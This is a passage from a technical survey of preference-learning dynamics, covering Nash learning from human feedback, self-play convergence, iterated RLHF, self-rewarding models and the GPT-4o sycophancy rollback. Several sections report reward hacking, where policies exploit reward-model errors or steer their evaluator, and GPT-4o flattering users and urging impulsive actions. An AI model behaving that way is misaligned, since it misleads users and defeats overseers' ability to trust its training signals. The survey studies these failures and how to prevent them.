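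An answer's score is its chance of being preferred to an answer from the current policy. The same answer therefore scores lower as the policy improves, even though the human preferences are fixed.

Training against a fixed set of opponents would be simpler than self-play, but it can favour the wrong answer. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time, so that A beats both rivals. If all three answers are equally common among the opponents, A wins 53% of its comparisons (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and B wins 63%, because B beats C so often. In self-play, C soon becomes rare, and once it makes up less than a ninth of the opponents' answers, A scores higher than B. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that for one standard training method, every fixed distribution of opponents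 fails in this way for some set of preferences.

### Why group preferences can be cyclic

A group can have circular preferences even if each member's are perfectly consistent. Suppose that annotators fall into three groups:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

Then 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. With these three rankings, it occurs whenever each group makes up less than half of the annotators. One person's choices can also be circular, for example if they judge some pairs by accuracy and others by length.

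In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a theorem from game theory to split preferences into a ranking and a cycle. They express each preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. In the example, averaging each answer's log-odds against all three answers gives scores of 0.22 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.30 for C. The remainder is a pure cycle in which each answer beats the next about 67% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the scores but not the cycle.

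Their preference model learns both parts. They report that a two-billion-parameter model gains 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. This small gain gives little reason to think that cycles are a large part of the preferences in that test. When training a policy, they start with the ranking and introduce the cycle gradually, so that the policy already gives good answers before it has to deal with the cycle.

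### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 as a way to define a best policy even when no answer beats all the others. Two policies, π and π′, each answer the same prompt, and each tries to win the comparison. The solution is the policy π that achieves

max over π, min over π′ of: P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π from reference) + τ × KL(π′ from reference).

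Subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes this a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides also have the same options and payoffs, so a single policy can play both, and developers can look for the equilibrium through self-play.

Without the KL terms, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the example with three groups of annotators, the equilibrium policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. C appears often because it is the only answer that beats A, even though it is the first choice of only the smallest group.

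With the KL terms, the equilibrium policy π* satisfies

π*(y) ∝ reference(y) × e^(w(y)/τ),

where w(y) is the chance that answer y beats an answer from π* itself. This is the formula for RLHF with a fixed reward model, except that the score now depends on the solution.

A randomized equilibrium may be unsuitable where users need consistent answers. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this by having a leader answer first and a follower reply after seeing that answer. Without KL terms, the leader gains nothing by randomizing. In the example, the leader picks A, which loses at most 55% of the time, and the follower replies with C.

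### Why the last model has to converge

The simplest form of self-play adds η × w(y) to the logarithm of each answer's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here η is the step size and w(y) is the win rate of answer y against the current policy. This update is unstable in a symmetric game of rock-paper-scissors where each answer beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. If the policy gives rock too often, paper scores well and becomes common, which then favours scissors, and so on around the cycle. The policy spirals away from the equal mix of the three answers, like a GAN whose two networks update simultaneously.

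If the steps are small, the average of all the policies from training is still close to the equilibrium, because their excesses toward different answers cancel out. Researchers call this average-iterate convergence. To use it, a developer would have to store every model from the training run and deploy them as a mixture, as in the averaging results for performative prediction. Averaging the models' parameters doesn't help, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, therefore call for last-iterate convergence, where the final model approaches the equilibrium.

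Last-iterate convergence can require more data than convergence of the average policy. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) compares the best possible rates when a learner sees only its own move and a noisy result. The average policy's error can fall like 1/√t over t rounds, but a high-probability guarantee for the last policy can improve only like 1/t^(1/4). Cutting the error tenfold would take 100 times as many rounds for the average policy and 10,000 times as many for the last. The paper also gives an algorithm that closes this gap when the learner can see the opponent's move, as it normally can in preference learning, where both answers are recorded. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) extends the result so that the dependence on the number of answers is also the best possible,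 up to logarithmic factors.

### Choosing a better opponent for each update

Several methods stop the spiral by changing the opponent that determines the scores. Extragradient updates take a trial step, score answers against the resulting policy, and then use those scores to update the original policy. Optimistic updates avoid the extra scoring by reusing the previous round's scores for the trial step. Proximal-point updates solve for a new policy that is consistent with scores measured against itself.

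The table shows how much a small deviation from equal odds grows or shrinks per round in rock-paper-scissors with a = 0.3, η = 2 and no pull towards a reference model.

| Update | Opponent that sets the scores | Factor per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain self-play | Current policy | 1.058 |
| Extragradient | Policy after a trial step | 0.946 |
| Optimistic | Policy after a trial step with old scores | 0.928 |
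| Proximal point | The new policy itself | 0.945 |

All three alternatives turn the outward spiral into an inward one, but each has conditions, and some are hard to meet with a language model.

Zhou, Fazel and Du prove that with exact extragradient updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy falls each round to at most 1 − ητ times its previous value. The step size η must be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. For three answers and τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step multiplies the bound by about 0.986 per round. For a million answers with the same τ, the bound would take about 14 million rounds to halve. Noise in the comparisons leaves an error that further training does not remove.

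Zhou and colleagues tested extragradient on a Gemma model with two billion parameters, using another Gemma model as the source of preferences. The best version beat the starting model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for plain self-play, and won about 57% of direct comparisons with plain self-play. But they chose the two best of ten checkpoints for each method, and for extragradient these came from the fifth and eighth rounds of training. The result shows that extragradient improved training, but it isn't evidence that the last model converged.

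They also report that the preferences in this test were non-transitive. One rival method, MPO, did slightly worse than another, Nash-MD, against the starting model, yet beat Nash-MD directly. This conflicts with a single Bradley–Terry score for each method, but it isn't a cycle, because MPO beat both Nash-MD and the starting model. Averaging over prompts could produce this pattern even if preferences on every prompt were transitive.

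Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study policies with general parameters, as in neural networks. They prove that plain self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, but they don't know whether it must be that strong or whether their proof just requires it. Their proximal method adds a second KL penalty towards the previous policy. This makes each step's game easier to solve, and the method converges without requiring a minimum strength for the original penalty. The proof still needs regularity conditions that ordinary neural networks may not meet.

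In practice, they replace the previous policy with a slowly updated average of the policy's parameters. This worked better than the alternatives on synthetic games with neural policies, and they found that extragradient's two steps were not enough to stabilize training. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and had a larger model judge the answers. The proximal version beat plain self-play 56% of the time, with a margin of error under two points. They left extragradient out of this comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand GPU-hours.

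Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that optimistic updates converge to the equilibrium of the original game without a KL penalty, which would shift that equilibrium. After an initial period, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The result requires that the product of the step size and the largest preference margin is below 1/2, and that at least one equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability.

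The last condition is severe for language. No equilibrium includes an answer that loses to every other answer, and a language model can produce endless nonsense that loses to every sensible answer. The bound on the initial period includes the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. If ε is 1%, this factor is a trillion. The researchers believe the bound is far from tight. In their simulated games, with 10 or 100 answers, optimistic updates did better than the regularized methods, but they lacked the resources to fine-tune a language model.

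### Three settings in repeated preference training

Developers often train in large rounds. They collect comparisons, optimize the policy on them, deploy the result and start again. The analysis by Chen, He and colleagues covers this situation for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which maximizes the chance of beating a sampled opponent minus a KL penalty. If π is the current policy, the next one is

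π_next(y) ∝ π(y)^α × reference(y)^(1−α) × e^(β·w(y)),

where w(y) is y's chance of beating an opponent's answer. The rule has three settings:

- α is how far the reference model follows the current policy. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 the developer replaces it with the latest model each round.
- λ is the share of opponents' answers that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source, such as an older model.
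- β is the strength of the update, equal to 1/τ in the earlier notation.

In rock-paper-scissors, with equal odds as the starting reference and the fixed source, giving all three answers equally often is an equilibrium. It is unstable if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

The two terms come from two effects on a small deviation. The reference model preserves a fraction α of it. The scores add a change βλa/√3 times as large as the deviation and at right angles to it, because an excess of A's alters the scores of the answers that beat A or lose to it, but not A's own score. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two effects together multiply the deviation's length by the square root of the left-hand side. The two-variable loop with raters who tire of a style gave the same formula, with 1 − k in place of α.

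The table applies the condition with a = 0.3, so that each answer beats the next 80% of the time.

| α | β | λ | α² + a²β²λ²/3 | Near the equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | Settles |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.33 | Oscillates |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | Settles |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | Oscillates |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.00 | Oscillates |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | Settles |

With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the threshold is β = 5. At β = 6, a small deviation grows by 15% per round and goes around the cycle in fewer than six rounds. Drawing half of the opponents' answers from a fixed source is enough to stop this growth, but it can also bring back the ranking error in the first example, where B outscored A by beating a weak answer.

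When the latest model replaces the reference each round (α = 1), the equilibrium is unstable for every positive β and λ. Each new policy stays close to the last, but nothing pulls it back to a fixed position. The proximal method also pulls towards the previous policy, but it is stable because it scores answers against the new policy instead of the old one. With α = 0.5, β = 6 and λ = 1, that change would reduce the factor per round from 1.15 to 0.35.

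Chen, He and colleagues recommend a smaller α, β or λ to stabilize the loop. Their formula also implies that the loop can be stable with a large α if β is small enough. When λ = 1, the loop has the same equilibrium as the Nash game with τ = (1 − α)/β. The last two rows of the table both have τ = 0.1 and therefore the same equilibrium, but only the last row is stable. It reaches the equilibrium in smaller steps, while the row with α = 0 overshoots because it fully optimizes against the latest policy every round. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise proves last-iterate convergence for a form of self-play whose step size depends on the structure of the preferences.

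These results describe only small deviations from the equilibrium. For any preferences and any starting policy, Chen, He and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a unique equilibrium if

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1,

where P is the table of win probabilities and the double bars denote its spectral norm, the most that the table can stretch a vector, after subtracting 1/2 from every entry. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the norm is √3 × 0.3, or about 0.52. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, convergence from anywhere is certain for β below about 1.9. Between 1.9 and 5, the equilibrium is locally stable, but this theorem doesn't say what happens from further away.

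Chen, He and colleagues prove that the norm is at most (K − 1)/2 for K possible answers. It can grow roughly in proportion to K, so the guarantee may require very weak updates when there are many answers. The norm is also large when preferences are strong but transitive, so the condition can fail even when there is no cycle to cause oscillation.

### Consistent preferences lead to collapse

If the preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy doesn't cycle, but it can collapse onto the top answer. Chen, He and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, where if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C at least as strongly as A is to B or B is to C. All Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. The theorem also needs a small extra assumption to exclude ties.

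At α = 1, the top answer's probability approaches 100%. If α and λ are both below 1, some variety remains, but the top answer's probability can still get arbitrarily close to 100% if β is large enough or α is close enough to 1.

For example, suppose there are only two answers, A and B, people prefer A 80% of the time, and the original reference model gives each half the time. A's win rate is then 0.3 higher than B's, whatever the mix of opponents. Each round multiplies the log-odds of A over B by α and adds 0.3β, so for α below 1 the log-odds settle at 0.3β/(1 − α). With β = 4, the policy ends up giving A 77% of the time at α = 0, 92% at α = 0.5, and 99.9994% at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the log-odds grow without limit.

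Letting the reference follow the policy therefore has the same long-run effect here as multiplying the KL penalty by 1 − α. At α = 0.9, the effective penalty is a tenth of the one the developer sets in each round, and the policy almost never gives the answer that a fifth of people prefer.

Chen, He and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference model can't fundamentally prevent this concentration. In the two-answer case, that is true at α = 1 but not at moderate settings. A reference that favoured B by 11 to 1 would cancel the preference for A at β = 4 and α = 0.5, but would make almost no difference at α = 0.9.

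### A simulation with HelpSteer ratings

To test the theory on less tidy preferences, Chen, He and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they picked one of the five qualities at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. Of the resulting sets of preferences, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 were cyclic. They left out the remaining third, which were neither.

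They then ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on each set. On average, a larger α or a larger βλ widened the oscillations in the cyclic sets and reduced the variety of answers in the transitive ones. The size of the oscillations differed greatly between sets with the same settings. When the researchers varied β and λ separately, a larger β consistently increased concentration in the transitive sets, but a larger share of on-policy data slightly reduced it.

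They repeated the simulations with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also oscillated and collapsed, but α had little effect on the size of its oscillations. Advice for IPO about how often to refresh the reference model may therefore not apply to DPO.

The cycles in 118 sets of four answers, under 2% of the total, arose because each pair was compared on a randomly chosen quality. Ratings on any single quality would have ranked the four answers. Real raters may switch criteria less often or more systematically, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often real preferences are cyclic.

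The experiment also simulated only the probabilities of four fixed answers, without retraining a language model. A real model can produce new answers, and training it on one prompt changes its answers to other prompts. Either effect could strengthen or weaken the oscillations.

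## Reward models retrained on the outputs of the model they score

In iterated RLHF, developers alternate between training the policy against the reward model and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. In self-play, by contrast, the policy's opponents change but the preferences behind the scores stay fixed.

Retraining the reward model is meant to prevent reward overoptimization, a failure seen with fixed reward models, which become unreliable as the policy moves away from the outputs they were trained on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the iterated method to Bai and colleagues, who adopted it in 2022 because their reward model had too little data on high-scoring answers.

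One round goes as follows:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Ask raters which answer in each pair is better.
3. Train a reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. Choose a starting point for the policy, such as its latest version or the original model.
5. Optimize the policy against the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from that starting point.

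After each retraining, the policy again moves to answers that the new reward model has not seen. The reward model's errors could shrink each round, or the policy could move from exploiting one error to exploiting the next. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators often stabilize their blind spots as they adapt to each other.

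### Four rounds with simulated raters

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF in simulation, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the retrained reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

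They varied three design choices:

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Data for training the reward model | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Score that the policy maximizes | Latest reward model; average or minimum over all reward models so far; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy's starting point | Original model; latest policy; a point between the previous start and the latest policy |

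In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at that divergence, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest round's comparisons, which were no more numerous than the first round's. The improvement therefore came partly from more recent data, not only from more data.

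Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed-size sample from the pool was only slightly better than the latest data alone, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from the larger dataset. Pooling needs no extra labels, but training the reward model takes longer each round.

Combining reward models helped less. At 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models' scores or their parameters did not clearly beat using the latest reward model. By the fourth round at 160 million, taking the average or minimum score came close to the results of pooling.

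The policy's starting point determined whether it could recover from a bad round. When each round continued from the latest policy, using sampled data, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. When each round restarted from the original model with the same kind of data, the gold score improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A better reward model can't help much if the policy no longer produces better answers for it to reward. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

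For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds. By then, the reward model's average scores were close to the gold scores, but the two score distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the plateau is a stable equilibrium or reflects how far a small policy can move from the same starting point in 6,000 steps. The gold model also stayed fixed, whereas real raters' standards may change.

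### Small score changes, large policy changes

Wolf and colleagues describe the loop as a case of performative prediction. The reward model is the deployed model, and it affects its own data because the data are answers from a policy optimized against it. The standard theorem guarantees convergence to a performatively stable reward model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues argue that this condition generally fails here, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best policy.

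When the KL penalty is weak, a small change in scores can greatly change the best policy. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the best policy gives the first one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), where gap is the first answer's lead in score and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues set τ to 0.0001. At that setting, the best policy gives the first answer 99.3% of the time if it leads by 0.0005, and 0.7% of the time if it trails by 0.0005. The steepest slope of this curve is 1/(4τ), so a stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to the scores but also limits how much it can improve. In practice, training for a limited number of steps also keeps the policy from reaching the optimum.

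The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. In the simulation, the better configurations improved and then levelled off. The theorem also assumes that the deployed model alone determines the data. Restarting from the original model roughly satisfies this assumption, because each policy depends only on the current reward model and chance. Continuing from the latest policy violates it, because the data depend on every earlier round.

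### The part of the gradient that standard training ignores

Gauthier and colleagues start from the Stackelberg account, in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's, and J(θ, φ) the policy's objective, which is its average score minus the KL penalty. Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the policy's outputs. By the chain rule, the full effect of changing the policy is

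dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest parameter steering. It reflects how new outputs change the training data, which changes the reward model and therefore the scores.

They prove that the steering term is equivalent to adding a bonus to each output's score. A policy that accounted for its influence would maximize

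r(y) + g · I(y),

where r(y) is the current score of output y. The influence I(y) is the direction and rate at which the reward model's parameters would shift if y got slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g measures how the policy's average score responds to each of those parameters. The bonus is therefore positive if training on y would raise the policy's average score.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer 5 when its true utility is 3. If the policy gives that answer more often, raters label it and retraining lowers its score. Standard training does not account for this correction and shifts probability towards the answer as if the 5 were permanent. By the time the reward model has been corrected, the policy may already favour another overrated answer. Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for the resulting fall in true utility, which can occur without the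 policy's outputs becoming less varied.

In one experiment, the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Outputs were points in ten dimensions, and true utility peaked at one target. Standard training first moved the policy towards the target, then away from it. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this failure. Keeping every past output in the training data also let the policy approach the target, but keeping the last 500 did not reliably help.

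These results suggest that a small reward model becomes less accurate elsewhere as it fits the current outputs, and that training on old data as well limits this loss of accuracy. They are consistent with the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where pooling did better, and with performative prediction, where retraining on all past data has a stabilizing effect.

A policy that accounts for its influence on the reward model will not necessarily serve raters better. The exact bonus depends on the average score, so an overrated output can earn a bonus if correcting its score would raise the reward model's scores for other outputs. The policy could then gain by steering the reward model instead of improving its answers.

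### Foresighted policy optimization

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with one row for each of the reward model's parameters, which is impractical for large models. FPO instead considers only how training on an output would change that output's own score, which also removes the incentive to raise scores elsewhere. When the reward model learns from numerical ratings by minimizing squared error, the correction is

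−γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where U(y) is the true utility, γ sets the strength, and ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how strongly the output's score responds to training on it. Overrated outputs lose points and underrated ones gain them.

This version needs the true utility, which developers don't have and could optimize directly if they did. Adding the correction to the score gives (1 − c)·r(y) + c·U(y), where c = γ‖∇r(y)‖², so it replaces part of the learned score with the true utility, which comes close to optimizing that utility directly. In one simulation, Gauthier and colleagues used a linear reward model and outputs with 50 dimensions, only three of which affected true utility. Standard training increasingly exploited the other 47, while FPO ended close to the target. But c equals 1.2 at the target, so the objective there relied entirely on true utility. The simulation is therefore weak evidence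 that FPO would work without access to true utility.

A second version, lookahead FPO, estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an output's score, the reward model was probably overrating it. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

r_new(y) + γ · (r_new(y) − r_old(y)).

Lookahead FPO extrapolates the reward model's latest change, much as optimistic updates do in self-play. For pairwise comparisons, it uses changes in the score gap between the two answers.

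Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy produced eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest corrected score. They retrained only the final layer of the reward model. Another language model then compared the answers the trained policies gave to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

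| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPO with true utility against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true utility against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Lookahead FPO, the version that developers could use, has a small advantage. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The p-value also reflects only variation between questions, not between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

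The experiment's measure of true utility was also unusual. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B rated answers by the probability it assigned to their words. The policy started from the same model, so maximizing this utility pulls it back towards its starting point, much like a KL penalty. The researchers compared the trained policies with one another but not with the starting model, so FPO's 63% win rate may partly reflect that it prevented damage from training.

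### Cooper: fresh labels from an answer checker

New labels are easy to obtain in mathematics because a program can often check the final answer. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested one such checker on 1,098 solutions. It accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, but it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions because it often fails to extract answers in unexpected formats. A reward model that is given a reference answer with each solution handles formats better, but a policy can learn to produce wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly.

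Cooper combines the two. The reward model scores the policy's solutions, and the checker supplies labels for retraining the reward model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average.
2. Cooper randomly picks one solution that the checker accepts, as an example of a correct solution.
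3. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer is wrong.
4. The reward model trains to score the correct solution above the rewritten one.

In the reliability test, 28% of the solutions that the checker rejected were correct, so using the policy's rejected solutions as the wrong examples would be simpler but would probably mislabel some correct ones. The drawback of rewriting is that the reward model doesn't train directly on the wrong solutions that the policy has learned to produce.

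Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using different sources of reward. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 54.63% | 54.6% |
| Checker only | 57.55% | 57.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.2% |
| Cooper | 58.05% | 58.0% |

The last column averages the five scores listed in the paper. The paper's own average for the fixed reward model, 38.91%, does not match those scores.

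With the fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward rose close to its maximum of 1. The final accuracy is much lower, at 29.70%. The decline may have continued after step 120, but Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

Training with the checker alone was also stable, although the checker never changed. Cooper's average was only half a point higher, and the margin was similar for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to adapt if the policy can't easily exploit it. Cooper's main achievement is making an exploitable reward model usable, with the checker as an anchor.

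Cooper's reward model kept an accuracy of about 89.7% on a separate benchmark throughout training, which indicates that the updates did not damage it. The fixed reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, but the training run that used it still failed. Accuracy on a fixed test is weak evidence of accuracy on the solutions that a policy finds by optimizing against the reward model.

### DynamicRubric: criteria written for the current answers

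Open-ended writing has no such checker. A fixed evaluator may also give nearly equal scores to a policy's answers to a prompt, because the answers become more alike as the policy improves. Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the average score in proportion to the gap between their scores, so without gaps there is no signal for improving the policy. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) proposes retraining the evaluator to distinguish the current policy's answers, to try to preserve the gaps.

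The evaluator consists of two language models. A rubric writer reads the prompt and eight answers from the policy, then writes yes/no criteria and gives each a weight. A frozen verifier applies the criteria to every answer. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

One reward for the rubric writer favours criteria that split the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half the answers meet it and zero when they all do. This reward doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones, because reversing every verdict would leave it unchanged. A second reward therefore depends on whether scores from the same criteria reproduce the ranking of a separate set of answers to the prompt. The rubric writer doesn't see those answers, so it can't tailor criteria to them.

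With both rewards, the rubric writer averaged 58.1% accuracy on six benchmarks of preference judgments. Its average fell to 56.9% without the ranked answers and to 52.7% without the reward for splitting. The ranked answers may have added little because the rubric writer's instructions already require it to phrase criteria so that "yes" means good. Without the ranked answers, drift could still build up over longer training.

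To compare stale and current data, the researchers trained the rubric writer on the original policy's answers, used it to train the policy, and then continued training the rubric writer on answers from either the original or the new policy. The new policy's answers gave larger gains, while the original policy's answers made the rubric writer worse on some benchmarks. The researchers also continued training the policy with either the old or the updated rubric writer, and the updated one gave better results on all four writing benchmarks.

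The comparison of rubric writers better isolates the effect of fresh data, because both versions received further training. In the comparison of policies, the updated rubric writer had also trained for longer, which could explain part of its advantage. Both comparisons cover only the second round, so they don't show whether the loop would stabilize.

DynamicRubric raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 38.5% to 67.1%. Training with rubrics that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote before seeing the answers gave a win rate of 58.5%. Language models judged the answers. Tencent has since deployed a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live trial, the model produced statistically significant increases in searches, time spent and positive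 user behaviour, though the researchers withheld the sizes of the effects.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Users' reactions can also mislead a developer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how both the training and the tests contributed.

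OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said that changes to memory and training data may also have contributed.

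When the KL penalty is weak, a modest change in the weights given to the reward signals can reverse the policy's behaviour. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. The honest answer leads by 0.1 when user ratings carry 30% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 when they carry 40%.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could share the bias of the new training signal. Ratings given just after an answer also can't capture consequences that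 appear weeks later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. This rollback resembles the restarts from an earlier policy in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. Training on the same signals could produce the same behaviour again, so OpenAI also said it would add measures of sycophancy to its tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when users' ratings looked good.

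## Self-rewarding language models: one model as writer and judge

Retraining a reward model requires new labels from people or an answer checker, while self-rewarding training needs almost none after the first stage. One language model writes answers, grades them and trains on its own grades, so every update changes both the generator and the evaluator. This saves labelling costs, but if the model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common, and there are no outside labels to correct the grades.

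### The original method

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method using Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. One round then goes as follows:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
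3. The same model grades every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The best- and worst-scoring answers form a training pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second.

They ran two such rounds. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

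| Model | Win rate | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model's judging improved even though the self-rewarding rounds added no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But the grading examples, which came from people, improved the judge more than the self-rewarding rounds did. The model fine-tuned without those examples agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Including them raised agreement by almost 14 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds raised it by another three.

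The answers also more than doubled in length, and automated graders tend to favour long answers. But the researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The models improved little at mathematics and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds were too few to observe this.

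### Training the judge as well

Training on pairs of answers teaches a model to write and affects its grading only indirectly, if at all. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which evaluates its gradings. The model grades each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compares pairs of written gradings for the answer whose grades vary most. The best and worst gradings then become a training pair for DPO. To keep answers from growing longer, the method also uses the shortest of the answers that score close to the top as the preferred answer in each answer pair.

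The researchers ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the method with ordinary self-rewarding, using the same length control for both. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

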